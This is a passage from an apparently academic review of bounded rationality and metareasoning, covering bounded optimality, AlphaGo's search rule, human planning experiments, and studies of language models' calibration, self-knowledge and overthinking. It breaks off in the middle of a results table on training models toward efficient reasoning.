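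These methods still take time and computation, which raises a problem of principle. Before the agent chooses between A and B, it has to decide whether to search the code, and before that, whether to calculate what the search is worth. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) describes this as a hierarchy of decision problems, each of which seems to improve on the one below for the same reason. If it was a mistake to ignore the time and computation needed to choose an action, it seems equally mistaken to ignore what is needed to decide how to make that choice.

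Some theorists answer by proving that above some level of the hierarchy every problem leads to the same action, or that the problems approach a limit that includes every way of deliberating. Thorstad raises several doubts, including that reaching the limit typically takes an uncountable number of levels, which has little to do with an agent that is short of time. One of the proofs he cites also works only if the agent's deliberation ends in the same action whatever the facts are, in which case the agent might as well not deliberate.

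### Choosing the program in advance

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by asking a different question. Good's type II rationality asks for the best deliberation behind each decision, but an agent can't usually find that deliberation without doing more work than it saves. They ask instead for the best program that a given machine can run. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program is

$$l^* = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, E)$$

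where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is how well the machine does in environment $E$ when it runs program $l$. The time a program spends thinking affects how well the machine does, so the costs of reasoning, and of reasoning about reasoning, are already included at every level.

Suppose instead that, in the first example, the deduction for searching the code is 0.05 on half of the agent's jobs and 0.15 on the other half. An agent that always searches gains 0.07 on each job with the smaller deduction and loses 0.03 on each of the others, for an average gain of 0.02. An agent that calculates the value of searching each time would search only on the jobs with the smaller deduction, for an average gain of 0.035 minus the deduction for calculating. If the deduction for calculating is more than 0.015, the agent would do better to search every time. But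 an engineer could do the calculation once and give the agent the rule "search if the deduction is less than 0.12". The agent would then get almost the whole average gain of 0.035.

Finding the best program also takes a lot of computation. The answer still works because the engineer does the search once, before the agent has to act, and the agent can use the resulting program for thousands of decisions. Russell and Subramanian constructed provably bounded-optimal agents only for a simple class of machines, which they illustrated with an automated mail sorter. For more complex systems they proposed a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on large enough problems, it would match the best program when run on a machine that is faster by some constant factor.

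A rule that an engineer chose in advance also depends on the environment staying the same. If the company reorganised its code so that the currency table worked 95% of the time, searching would improve the decision by only 0.015, less than the 0.05 deducted for the search. The agent's rule would still make it search. To stop, it would need either a new rule from the engineer or some way of learning from its jobs that searching is no longer worthwhile.

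Even a good rule sometimes produces a bad decision. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, although the right answer is five. Accepting quick answers without checking them saves effort and usually does no harm, and catching every wrong one would require checking them all. Someone who answers ten cents may therefore have managed her thinking well. Thorstad argues for judging an action separately from the thinking behind it. One bad repair is likewise weak evidence that an AI agent divides its effort badly, so a tester needs to look at the agent's results and the effort it spends over many jobs.

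### How AlphaGo chose which branch to search

AlphaGo's search is a successful case of a rule that engineers chose in advance. To add a branch to its tree of moves, the program starts from the current position and follows moves until it reaches the edge. It evaluates the position there, using a neural network and a fast simulated game, and then updates the average result of every move along the way. At each position in the tree it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

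$$Q(a) + k\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}.$$

$Q(a)$ is the average result of earlier searches through that move, and $P(a)$ is the probability that another neural network gave the move before any search. The program has searched the move $n(a)$ times, out of $N$ searches from this position. The constant $k$ sets how strongly the program favours moves it has searched little.

For example, suppose that $k = 1$ and the program has searched one move 49 times, with an average result of 0.6, and another 15 times, with an average of 0.5. If the network gave both moves a probability of 0.5, their scores are $0.6 + 0.08 = 0.68$ and $0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75$, so the program searches the second move next, even though its average is lower. If the network had given them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the scores would be about 0.74 and 0.55, and the program would continue searching the first move. When time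 runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has searched most.

The formula only loosely matches Russell's description in *Human Compatible*, where the program chooses branches by how much they are likely to improve its final move. It has no term for the chance that a search will change the choice. Hay and colleagues, Russell among them, had earlier criticised UCT, a close relative of this formula, for the same omission. UCT comes from the mathematics of gamblers who face several slot machines. A gambler pays money for every pull, so he should mostly play machines that seem good. Simulating a bad move in Go uses only computing time, so a program should be more willing to investigate moves that look poor. The gambling problem also goes on forever, so a Go program needs a separate rule for when to stop searching.

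Hay and colleagues tested an alternative on a small nine-by-nine board by modifying Pachi, then a strong Go program. For the first move of each branch, their version chose simulations by estimating how much they could improve the decision. It also stopped when no simulation seemed worth the computing time and saved the unused ones for later turns. With 10,000 simulations per turn, it won 64% of games against the version with UCT. The advantage was smaller with many more or many fewer simulations. Deeper in the tree, the program still used UCT because the team had nothing better to propose.

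Another limit of AlphaGo's rule is that the order in which it ranks two moves doesn't depend on how good a third move looks. One of Hay and colleagues' examples shows why it sometimes should. Option X is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal chances, option Y is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal chances, and investigating either one lowers the agent's final score by 0.2. If the only other option is poor, the agent should investigate X first, for an expected score of 1.05 compared with 1.01 if it starts with Y. If the agent also has an option that is certain to be worth 1, it should start with Y, for 1.20 compared with 1.14, because it can fall back on the certain option if Y turns out badly. No method that scores each option separately can change the order of investigation in this way.

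The rule worked for AlphaGo because every unit of computation takes about the same time and produces an estimate, on the same scale, of who will win. The program can therefore count the units and average their results. Russell attributed more varied kinds of thinking to Lee Sedol, and their results can't be averaged this way. The billing agent's computations are just as varied. Reading a file, running a test and asking a colleague about Kuwaiti accounting take very different amounts of time, and one may be useful only because it suggests another. In principle, the agent can still use the value of computation, judging each step by its effect on the final decision. But it would have to predict that effect for each kind of step, including kinds it has never tried and has no record of.

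### How people choose what to plan

People can't do these calculations in their heads, but they might still behave roughly as if they had. A team of psychologists tested this in four experiments reported in 2022. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web, three steps at a time, and gained or lost five or ten points at each place they reached. The values were hidden, but participants could reveal them one at a time by clicking, with a three-second wait after each click, and could start moving at any point. The clicks let the researchers observe planning, which is normally invisible, and the waits made it take time. The web had only eight routes, but there were over four billion possible patterns of revealed values.

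The team calculated the best clicking strategy for a range of costs and compared it with the choices of 95 people. Participants earned 0.92 points less per round than the best strategy would have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking. They explored the most promising route 82% of the time, compared with 52% for random clicks. Like the best strategy, they tended to stop when one route was well ahead of the next best, although the lead affected them less than it should have. The one-step rule earned fewer points and predicted people's clicks poorly.

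The best strategy fit 45 participants most closely, but a simple habit of exploring the most promising route fit almost as many, 41, so these results alone don't show that people adjust their planning to the situation. The team therefore changed where the large gains and losses were in the second experiment. People tended to compare the first steps of several routes when the large values came at the start, and to follow one route all the way when they came at the end. Both changes were in the direction the theory predicts. In the third experiment, participants could click anywhere, and they often started from the end of the web if the largest values were there.

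They also preferred to click in the order in which the spider would move. When the values were equally spread, 92% of their clicks followed this order, compared with 76% for the best strategy, though the difference hardly reduced their scores. The same preference appeared in the fourth experiment, in which participants planned a road trip and typed in the names of cities to see hotel prices. The psychologists suggested that people find it easier to imagine events in order, and their model predicted behaviour better once they added this preference.

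The experiments are good evidence that people adapt their planning in small, regular problems with practice and quick feedback, but weaker evidence about planning in general. Revealed values stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them, and nothing in the web happened by chance. Clicking to uncover a number may also differ from working something out. The team did not explain how people find a nearly optimal strategy without solving a problem with billions of states.

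In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose a general method based on the same idea. A researcher describes the problem a mind has to solve and the brain's limits, works out the best use of those limited resources, and compares it with what people do. Any mismatch suggests a limit the researcher missed. This method is close to bounded optimality, but applied to a brain instead of a machine.

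Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that resource-rational analysis sometimes turns from a method into a claim that people use their resources in the best way. If a researcher can add a new limit after every mismatch between model and behaviour, almost any behaviour will look optimal. The road-trip model is open to some of this criticism because the team added the preference for planning in order after seeing it in an earlier experiment. However, the model also predicted that people would change their strategy when the large values moved, and this prediction did not depend on the added preference and could have proved false.

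Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepts the method for studying the mind but is not convinced that it can settle what counts as rational. Other critics point to behaviour that limited computing power doesn't obviously explain. For example, members of a cult who predicted that the world would end on a certain date held their beliefs more strongly after the date had passed. Ignoring the failed prediction might have saved them effort, but saving effort doesn't easily explain why the failure made them more certain.

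## Monitoring one's own knowledge and progress

To decide whether to keep thinking, an agent has to judge its own work as well as the problem. Suppose the billing agent gets 30% of its repairs wrong. A wrong repair loses the company $1,000, while a review costs $100 and always catches the mistake, so a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%. An agent that is 95% sure of every repair never requests a review, and the company loses an average of $300 per job. Reviewing every repair would reduce the loss to $100. If the agent could tell its wrong repairs from its right ones, it could request reviews of only the wrong ones, which would reduce the average loss to $30.

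### Calibration and sensitivity

The overconfident agent is poorly calibrated, because its stated confidence does not match the share of its work that is correct. Better calibration alone would reduce the loss to $100. Reducing it to $30 requires metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

A system can have one without the other. Take two models that each answer 60% of questions correctly. One states 60% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue about which answers to recheck. The other states 90% when it is right and 15% when it is wrong. To calculate a model's calibration error, researchers group its answers by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy. For this model the result is

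$$0.6 \times |0.90 - 1| + 0.4 \times |0.15 - 0| = 0.12.$$

The other model is worse calibrated than the constant model, but it always gives higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. If each model makes 40 mistakes in 100 answers and a user has time to recheck 40, a user of the constant model would have to pick at random, because every answer has the same confidence, and would find about 16 of the mistakes. A user of the other model could recheck the 40 answers with the lowest confidence and find all 40 mistakes.

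Poor calibration is also easier to repair than an inability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a system is always right when it gives 90% confidence and always wrong when it gives 15%, anyone with a record of its past answers can read those numbers as "certainly right" and "certainly wrong". If it gives 60% for every answer, relabelling that number can't show which answers are more likely to be right.

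The usual measure of sensitivity is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant model scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the other model scores 1.

AUROC partly reflects how good a system is at the task itself. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, treats a choice between two options as a judgement of noisy evidence. Task ability, written $d'$, is the average distance between the evidence for the two options, in units of the noise. Suppose a system always picks the better-supported option and its confidence exactly follows the strength of the evidence. With $d' = 1$, it answers 69% of questions correctly and has an AUROC of 0.66. With $d' = 2$, the figures are 84% and 0.80. The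 system uses its evidence perfectly in both cases, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better on the easier task. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) warns that an easy task can therefore make metacognition look good by accident.

The ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ corrects for this. Meta-$d'$ is the task ability a system would need to produce the observed confidence ratings if it used its evidence perfectly. Dividing it by the system's actual ability, $d'$, gives 1 in both examples. A ratio below 1 means that the system rated its confidence without some of the evidence behind its answers, and a ratio above 1 means that it used additional information.

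Liu and colleagues cite a comparison by Cacioli in which AUROC and the ratio ranked the same models in exactly opposite orders. The ratio is hard to apply to open-ended work such as repairing billing code, because the standard method needs a fixed set of possible answers. The rating scale also affects how informative models' ratings are. In an experiment by Dai that Liu and colleagues describe, over 75% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 produced more informative ratings.

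### Games instead of ratings

A language model is trained on many examples of people expressing confidence and doubt, so it can produce a plausible confidence rating without using any information about itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids such ratings by adapting tests for animals, which can show uncertainty by skipping a difficult trial. It tests models released between early 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on about 950 questions covering science and obscure facts.

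In his Delegate Game, a model can answer each question or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The team scores the same as the model alone if the model always answers, and the same as the teammate if it always delegates. To beat both scores, the model has to keep the questions it can answer and pass on the others. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat both, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

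Many of the other models showed some of this ability. They were more likely to keep questions they had answered correctly in an earlier test, even after Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's topic and length. The correlation never exceeded 0.3, but it reached nearly 0.5 when he replaced correctness with the model's earlier uncertainty, measured by how evenly it had spread its probability over the possible answers. Newer models generally did better.

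Other habits also led models to delegate poorly. Some models, especially OpenAI's, tended not to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they were better than average at answering them. Nearly 30% of the features that predicted delegation were misleading in this way.

In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a question it has already answered. The experimenter tells it that it was wrong, without showing it its earlier answer, and asks for a different one. To succeed reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Ackerman compared the results with a version in which the experimenter said only that the answer had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but even the best made only about half the required changes. Three OpenAI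 models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, improved on both sets of questions in ways that random guessing, picking implausible answers or adding noise could not explain. Predicting an answer therefore seems to be a separate ability from judging whether the answer will be right.

### Predicting success before and during a job

An agent deciding whether to take on a job needs to judge its chances of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then had them try the tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models made better estimates, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

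The team then offered each model nine contracts in sequence, which paid $1 for a working program and deducted $1 for a failure. Each model could solve about half of the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the offers, and its profits rose.

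Claude earned more because it had become cautious enough to use the judgement it already had, though it had hardly become better at telling good contracts from bad ones. For example, if 65% of the contracts in the more promising half are solvable, a model that accepts only that half earns $0.5 \times (0.65 - 0.35)$, or 15 cents per offer. Barkan and colleagues found that all the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates. The problem was the estimates, which stayed above 50% on average even after repeated failures.

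Monitoring should become easier during a job, as an agent sees more of the problem. To test this, the team gave ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 499 software repairs and asked for a new estimate of their chance of success after each command. Only four of the ten could separate successes from failures significantly better after submitting their work than after their first step. The Claude Sonnet models improved at first, because their confidence rose quickly on repairs they would complete. Their confidence then rose on repairs they would fail too, and their estimates became less informative than at the start. Several recovered when the team asked them to reflect on the finished repair. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents' confidence instead fell as they worked, but by similar amounts whether they were going to succeed or fail. In both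 studies, confidence partly followed how long the agent had been working, which is a poor guide to when it should stop.

People can also look back on a task and revise their opinion of how well they did. *Quantifying uncert-AInty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with language models on questions that included trivia and hand-drawn pictures. According to Barkan and colleagues, the models' confidence was typically at least as accurate as people's. But Liu and colleagues report that the models were largely overconfident and, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence to their earlier performance. Claude's caution in the contract experiment suggests that not all models have this limitation, at least when they receive the result of each attempt.

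Training a model to reason does not automatically improve its self-assessment. The reasoning models in the software experiment judged their chances of success no better than the others did. Liu and colleagues also describe a study by Sha and colleagues in which long chains of reasoning improved accuracy but made self-assessment worse. Training smaller models on a larger model's reasoning also reduced their sensitivity. Sha and colleagues attribute the loss to the many intermediate steps, which make an answer harder to evaluate, although they tested only tasks that involved manipulating digits. Ackerman noticed that after reasoning, models often put nearly all their probability on one answer, which left little trace of doubt.

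### Reporting and changing internal activity

Some researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, as well as its answers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, a technique in which people watch a measurement of their own brain activity and try to change it. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models received up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1. The label depended on the model's own activations while it processed the sentence, measured along one of the many directions in which they can vary.

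The models learned to predict the labels of new sentences, and did this best when the direction corresponded to morality. They could also write sentences that produced a requested label. When the researchers supplied the sentence, so that the models could change only how they processed the words, the effect was much smaller. The researchers concluded that models can monitor and control a small part of their internal activity.

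Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) offered a simpler explanation in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. If the sentences labelled 1 are about helping people, anyone reading them can guess the label of the next kind act, or write another such sentence, without access to the model's activations. They therefore had four Llama and Qwen models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score based on its activations and was supposed to raise that score without knowing what it measured.

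In the main test of sentiment, the activations became more positive over time whether the score rewarded positive sentiment, negative sentiment or nothing in particular. The reward had a statistically significant effect in some comparisons, but the effects were small and inconsistent. This undermines the earlier evidence but doesn't prove that models lack access to their activations. The new task required them to discover an unknown target by trial and error, and human neurofeedback typically takes hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in the brain. In October 2026, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues) found a small but consistent effect with fixed sentences in three of ten open-weight models, some of them released that year.

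Researchers can also change a model's activations directly and see whether its report changes accordingly. In one such test, they add the internal pattern for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation and ask whether the model detects it. Liu and colleagues report that models sometimes do, as in Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), but that the ability is fragile. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) also changed activations to test whether Gemma and Llama models could report which internal belief was dominant. The models' reports often shifted with these changes.

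These interventions show that a model isn't only guessing from the visible text. They don't fully establish monitoring, because a changed activation affects everything the model computes afterwards. An added pattern for "bread" may make the word "bread" more likely in any answer, including one about the model's own state. It would be stronger evidence if the model correctly reported that something was unusual before the concept appeared in its output.

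### Self-knowledge or a sense of what is hard?

A model might predict its own results well simply because it has learned which questions are hard. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this possibility with 20 models and six benchmarks. They asked each model whether it could answer a question and, separately, had it try. If the models could judge their own abilities, then on questions where one model said yes and another said no, the one that said yes should have done better.

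Differences in confidence between models rarely tracked differences in performance closely. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the two was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on one set of mathematics problems, and it disappeared among models of similar ability. The models mostly agreed about which factual questions were hard and differed mainly in how easily they said yes.

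Moran and Whiting also repeated the confidence question 20 times for one model on each benchmark, except general knowledge, where they used two. They compared the model's share of yes answers with the average judgement of all the models, and with a simple statistical classifier. The classifier used features of the question and of the text the model wrote while judging its confidence, such as how often it contained "maybe" or "wait". The figures are AUROCs for predicting whether the model's answer was right.

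| Benchmark | Model | Model's own judgement | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.788 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.703 |
| Mixed subjects | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.706 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.539 |
| Harder mathematics (Omni-MATH) | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.619 |
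| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.683 |

The average of all the models' estimates predicted a model's success better than its own estimate in six of the seven comparisons, and almost equally well in the other. Some of this advantage comes from averaging itself, since the average of many rough estimates tends to be more accurate than a single one. Even so, a company choosing between models gains little from asking each one to estimate its own chance of success.

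The apparent exception was MATH, where differences in confidence did predict which of two equally able models would succeed. Moran and Whiting found that the reasoning models often solved the problem when asked only whether they could. They don't count this as metacognition, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. Having a model attempt a problem is a good way for a user to find out whether it can solve it. But if the model has to solve the problem before it can judge its ability, it can't use that judgement to save effort, which is much of the reason for having it.

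Ackerman's results are harder to explain as a general sense of difficulty, because he controlled for many visible signs that a question is difficult. For some models, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. But a question can be easy for people and hard for language models, and these controls could miss a model's general knowledge of which questions are hard for language models. Ackerman also measured decisions to delegate, whereas Moran and Whiting measured yes-or-no statements, and a model's decision might use information that its statements don't reflect.

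Comparing a model with an outside observer can help show whether the model's reports about itself draw on self-knowledge. Aoki and colleagues describe a test of whether models can report their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is. A model that had just written a "crazy" sentence tended to report a high temperature whatever the setting was, and a different model reading the same text guessed equally well. By contrast, Moran and Whiting cite work by Binder and colleagues in which specially trained models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could.

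For an even clearer test, researchers could train one copy of a model on an invented fact, like those in O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, and leave another copy untouched. Before trying to answer a question about the fact, each copy would judge whether it could answer it. The question would look equally hard to both, so if only the trained copy became more confident, and only about facts it had learned, a general sense of difficulty could not explain the difference.

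A model that learns cumulatively would need this more specific self-knowledge. A sense of what language models usually find hard may be enough for a model whose abilities never change. But after six months of work on the billing code, an agent with good notes can do jobs that the same model couldn't do without them. If it judged its chances by what language models generally find hard, it would waste time checking things it had already mastered.

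The evidence does not show how well the leading models of late 2026 monitor themselves. The newest commercial models in Moran and Whiting's experiments included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and those in Ackerman's and Barkan's were older. The trends are too mixed to extrapolate from, since newer models did better in Ackerman's games but often did not make better predictions in Barkan's experiments.

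### Information that does not change behaviour

Models often contain better information about their chances of success than their decisions reflect. In the legal benchmark, Gemini Flash's own judgement was slightly worse than a coin toss, while the classifier scored 0.662 using the question alone and 0.788 when it also had the model's written reasoning. The classifier had an advantage because Moran and Whiting trained it on answers already marked right or wrong. But it only counted words and other simple features of text the model had just written, so that text contained useful signs of doubt that the model made little use of.

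Liu and colleagues cite research in which a model's activations contained information that predicted success, but the model often failed to adapt its behaviour to that information. Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations, to help decide when the model should use an outside tool. The decisions improved, but only because the researchers had added a program to read the information and act on it.

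## Allocating a language model's thinking

A system that can judge which jobs are hard also needs ways to spend more effort on some than on others. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so the simplest way for it to think more is to write a longer chain of thought. It may use some of the extra text to backtrack, dropping one line of reasoning and trying another. A harness can run several attempts in parallel and choose among the answers. An agent can also call a tool, such as a program that runs tests, or delegate part of the work to other agents.

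Suppose a model finds the cause of a billing fault in 30% of its attempts. Four independent attempts will include at least one right answer $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, of the time. That is a large gain if a test can identify the right answer. Without a test, the harness might pick the most common answer, and if 40% of attempts lead to the same wrong one, adding attempts makes the harness more likely to pick it. A message to a colleague might reveal what an undocumented abbreviation means, but longer reasoning or more attempts will not.

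### Ten units of effort for two problems

Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to spend on two problems. On the easy one, it has a 90% chance of success after two units and gains one percentage point with each further unit. On the hard one, each unit adds 8 points. If the agent splits its effort equally, its chances are 93% and 40%, so it solves 1.33 problems on average. If it moves three units from the easy problem to the hard one, its chances become 90% and 64%, and the average rises to 1.54.

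In this example, the agent can find the best split by giving each unit to the problem where it adds most, which is a simple use of the value of computation. The rule fails if effort on the hard problem helps only at the end. If the agent has no chance of solving that problem with fewer than eight units and a 64% chance with eight, none of the first seven units looks worthwhile on its own. With only seven units left, the agent should skip the problem. It therefore needs to predict roughly how its chances will change as it spends more units, before it has done most of the work.

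### Too much thought on easy questions

The first reasoning models, which developers trained to write long chains of thought, often wrote far too much on easy questions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes 2024 work by Chen and colleagues, who found that on trivial problems these models' outputs were tens or even hundreds of times longer than those of ordinary models, with hardly any gain in accuracy. Another survey, *Don't Overthink It* (2025), notes that even "What is 2 + 3?" can trigger a full chain of thought.

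*THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (2025) measures wasted thinking by comparing the length of each chain of thought with the shortest one that led any tested model to the right answer. Reasoning models exceeded this minimum by much more than other models did. The measure probably exaggerates the waste, because the shortest correct answer may have been a lucky guess.

Longer reasoning may also reduce accuracy. The 2026 survey reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, but this alone doesn't show that length is the cause, since hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) provides better evidence. It looks for the earliest point in a chain of reasoning at which the right answer could be recovered. Models often reached that point long before they stopped, and continuing sometimes reduced accuracy, more often on free-form questions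 than on multiple-choice ones. Overthinking therefore persisted after the models of 2024. However, some of the reasoning that looked wasted was checking, because the models, unlike the researchers, didn't have the right answer to compare against.

Rechecking answers can help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Suppose each recheck repairs 20% of wrong answers but spoils 5% of right ones. One recheck would then raise an accuracy of 50% to 57.5%, but lower an accuracy of 90% to 87.5%. With repeated rechecks, accuracy approaches 80% from either starting point. The model should therefore recheck only when its chance of being right is below 80%, and to do that it needs a usable measure of its own confidence.

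A model may keep reasoning even after judging a question correctly. The 2026 survey describes a study by Fan and colleagues in which models detected early on that a question lacked necessary information, then kept generating guesses about what the user had meant. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the models failed at control despite successful monitoring.

An agent can also overthink by reasoning about the world when it could act and find out. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) examined this in OpenAI's o1, which has a setting for how much it reasons. Its overthinking scores were 35% higher on the low setting than on the high one, so limiting the length of an agent's reasoning may be the wrong remedy. The billing agent might need more thought to work out which test would settle a question, and could then run that test instead of speculating.

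### Leaving good ideas too early

Reasoning models can also abandon a good idea too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) examined wrong answers from o1-like models on three difficult question sets and found that the models often switched approach. A notable share of their first few ideas could have led to the right answer if the models had pursued them, which suggests that they weren't switching simply because they didn't understand the problem.

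*SmartSwitch* (2025) counted how often models dropped an idea within about 100 tokens. Models did this more often on harder mathematics problems and in wrong answers. Again, difficulty could explain both the switching and the mistakes, so to find out whether switching causes errors, a researcher has to change how often a model switches.

Training can change how a language model allocates its thinking. *SteadyThought* (2026) divides a response into a sequence of thoughts and finds points where the model has just begun a promising one, meaning one that can lead to the right answer. It then trains the model to prefer continuations that complete the thought over ones that abandon it. Because these comparisons all start from promising thoughts, a fair test would also check whether the trained model still abandons bad ones.

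In a single answer, a model can write too much overall and still develop each idea too little. For example, it may write ten thousand tokens without using more than a hundred on any one idea. Cutting the answer short would leave a good idea unfinished.

### Telling a model to plan, monitor and evaluate

Prompting needs no training, so it is the easiest remedy to try. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) told models to work in three phases taken from the psychologist Ann Brown. A model first plans its approach, then monitors its steps as it carries out the plan, and finally evaluates the result. They tested Llama 3, which has no special training in reasoning, and Qwen3, which writes a chain of thought by default. Each model has about eight billion weights. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

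| Test | Model | Ordinary prompt | "Step by step" | Three phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Llama 3 | 80.7 | 78.0 | 69.6 |
| School mathematics | Qwen3 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| Correcting errors | Llama 3 | 52.9 | 75.0 | 68.1 |
| Correcting errors | Qwen3 | 79.0 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Writing short programs | Llama 3 | 64.6 | 69.8 | 66.5 |
| Writing short programs | Qwen3 | 74.9 | 85.3 | 79.4 |

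The three phases lowered Llama 3's score in school mathematics by 11 points. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that following the format distracted the model from the problem. The phases helped Llama 3 correct errors, but asking it to work step by step helped more. Qwen3 handled the structure better, although it also wrote better programs with the simpler instruction.

The prompt may be more useful for recovering from mistakes. In a manually reviewed sample of Qwen3's answers, the model fixed 12 of 24 initial errors with the three-phase prompt and 7 of 43 with the other prompts combined. With the step-by-step prompt alone, it fixed 3 of 12 errors, so the comparison with ordinary chain of thought is based on very few cases. Readers also found the three-phase answers more trustworthy, but an answer can look careful without being more accurate.

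### Limits and effort settings

Developers and users can also control the length of reasoning from outside the model. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. In budget forcing, software ends a chain of thought at a set limit or makes the model continue. TALE-EP has the model estimate how many tokens a question needs, then includes that estimate in the prompt for its answer.

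Commercial products give users some of this control. Users can choose an effort setting on o1 and control the length of reasoning in Anthropic's Claude 3.7, released in early 2025. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, object that a budget set in advance doesn't adapt to each question. If the billing company chose high effort for the whole day, it would pay for long reasoning about renaming a column as well as about currency rules. To avoid this, the user would have to judge each job's difficulty, which the company wanted the agent to do.

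A router automatically sets how much computation each question gets. Some routers send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Others choose how a single model should work. For example, AdaptThink uses reinforcement learning to teach a model when to reason and when to answer directly.

Elenjical and colleagues tried a simpler version in which the model first labelled each question "fast" or "slow". Fast questions got the ordinary prompt and slow ones got the three phases. With Llama 3, this led to too much slow processing on one test and too little on another. In school mathematics, the score stayed at exactly 69.6%, so the model apparently labelled nearly every question "slow", even though the ordinary prompt scored 80.7%. On the error-correction test, the score fell from 68.1% to 57.3%. The researchers think the model labelled short questions "fast" even when they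 were hard. Questions labelled "fast" also couldn't be moved to the slow path later. They suggest starting with little effort and adding more if the model remains uncertain, since attempting a question would reveal some of its difficulty.

### Rewarding useful reasoning

A developer can instead train a model to use fewer tokens. The usual method adds a length penalty to the reward for correct answers. De Sabbata and colleagues based their reward on the value of computation. For a question $x$, a right answer $y$ and a chain of thought $z$, it is

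$$R(x,y,z) = \log \pi(y \mid z,x) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives the right answer, with or without the chain, $l(z)$ is the number of tokens in the chain, and $\gamma$ is the price per token. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning helped.

Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per token and the model would answer a question correctly 20% of the time without reasoning. A chain of 50 tokens that raises this to 80% gives a net reward of $1.39 - 0.50 = 0.89$. A chain of 120 tokens that raises it to 90% gives only $1.50 - 1.20 = 0.30$. If the model were already 95% likely to be right, even perfect reasoning could add only 0.05, so the penalty for any chain longer than five tokens would exceed the gain.

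In training, the model wrote four chains for each question. The researchers discarded those with below-average rewards for that question, trained the model on the rest, and repeated the process for five rounds. Because they compared only chains for the same question, the middle term of the formula was the same for all four and could not affect which ones they kept. The method therefore rewards a high probability of the right answer and penalizes length. It can still teach a model to adapt. On an easy question, all four chains probably lead to the right answer, so the shortest one gets the highest reward.

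The team compared their method with STaR, which trains a model on any chain of reasoning that ends in the right answer. The tests covered science, common sense, school mathematics and logic.

| Model | Method | Score | Tokens per answer | Reduction in length on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 34% |
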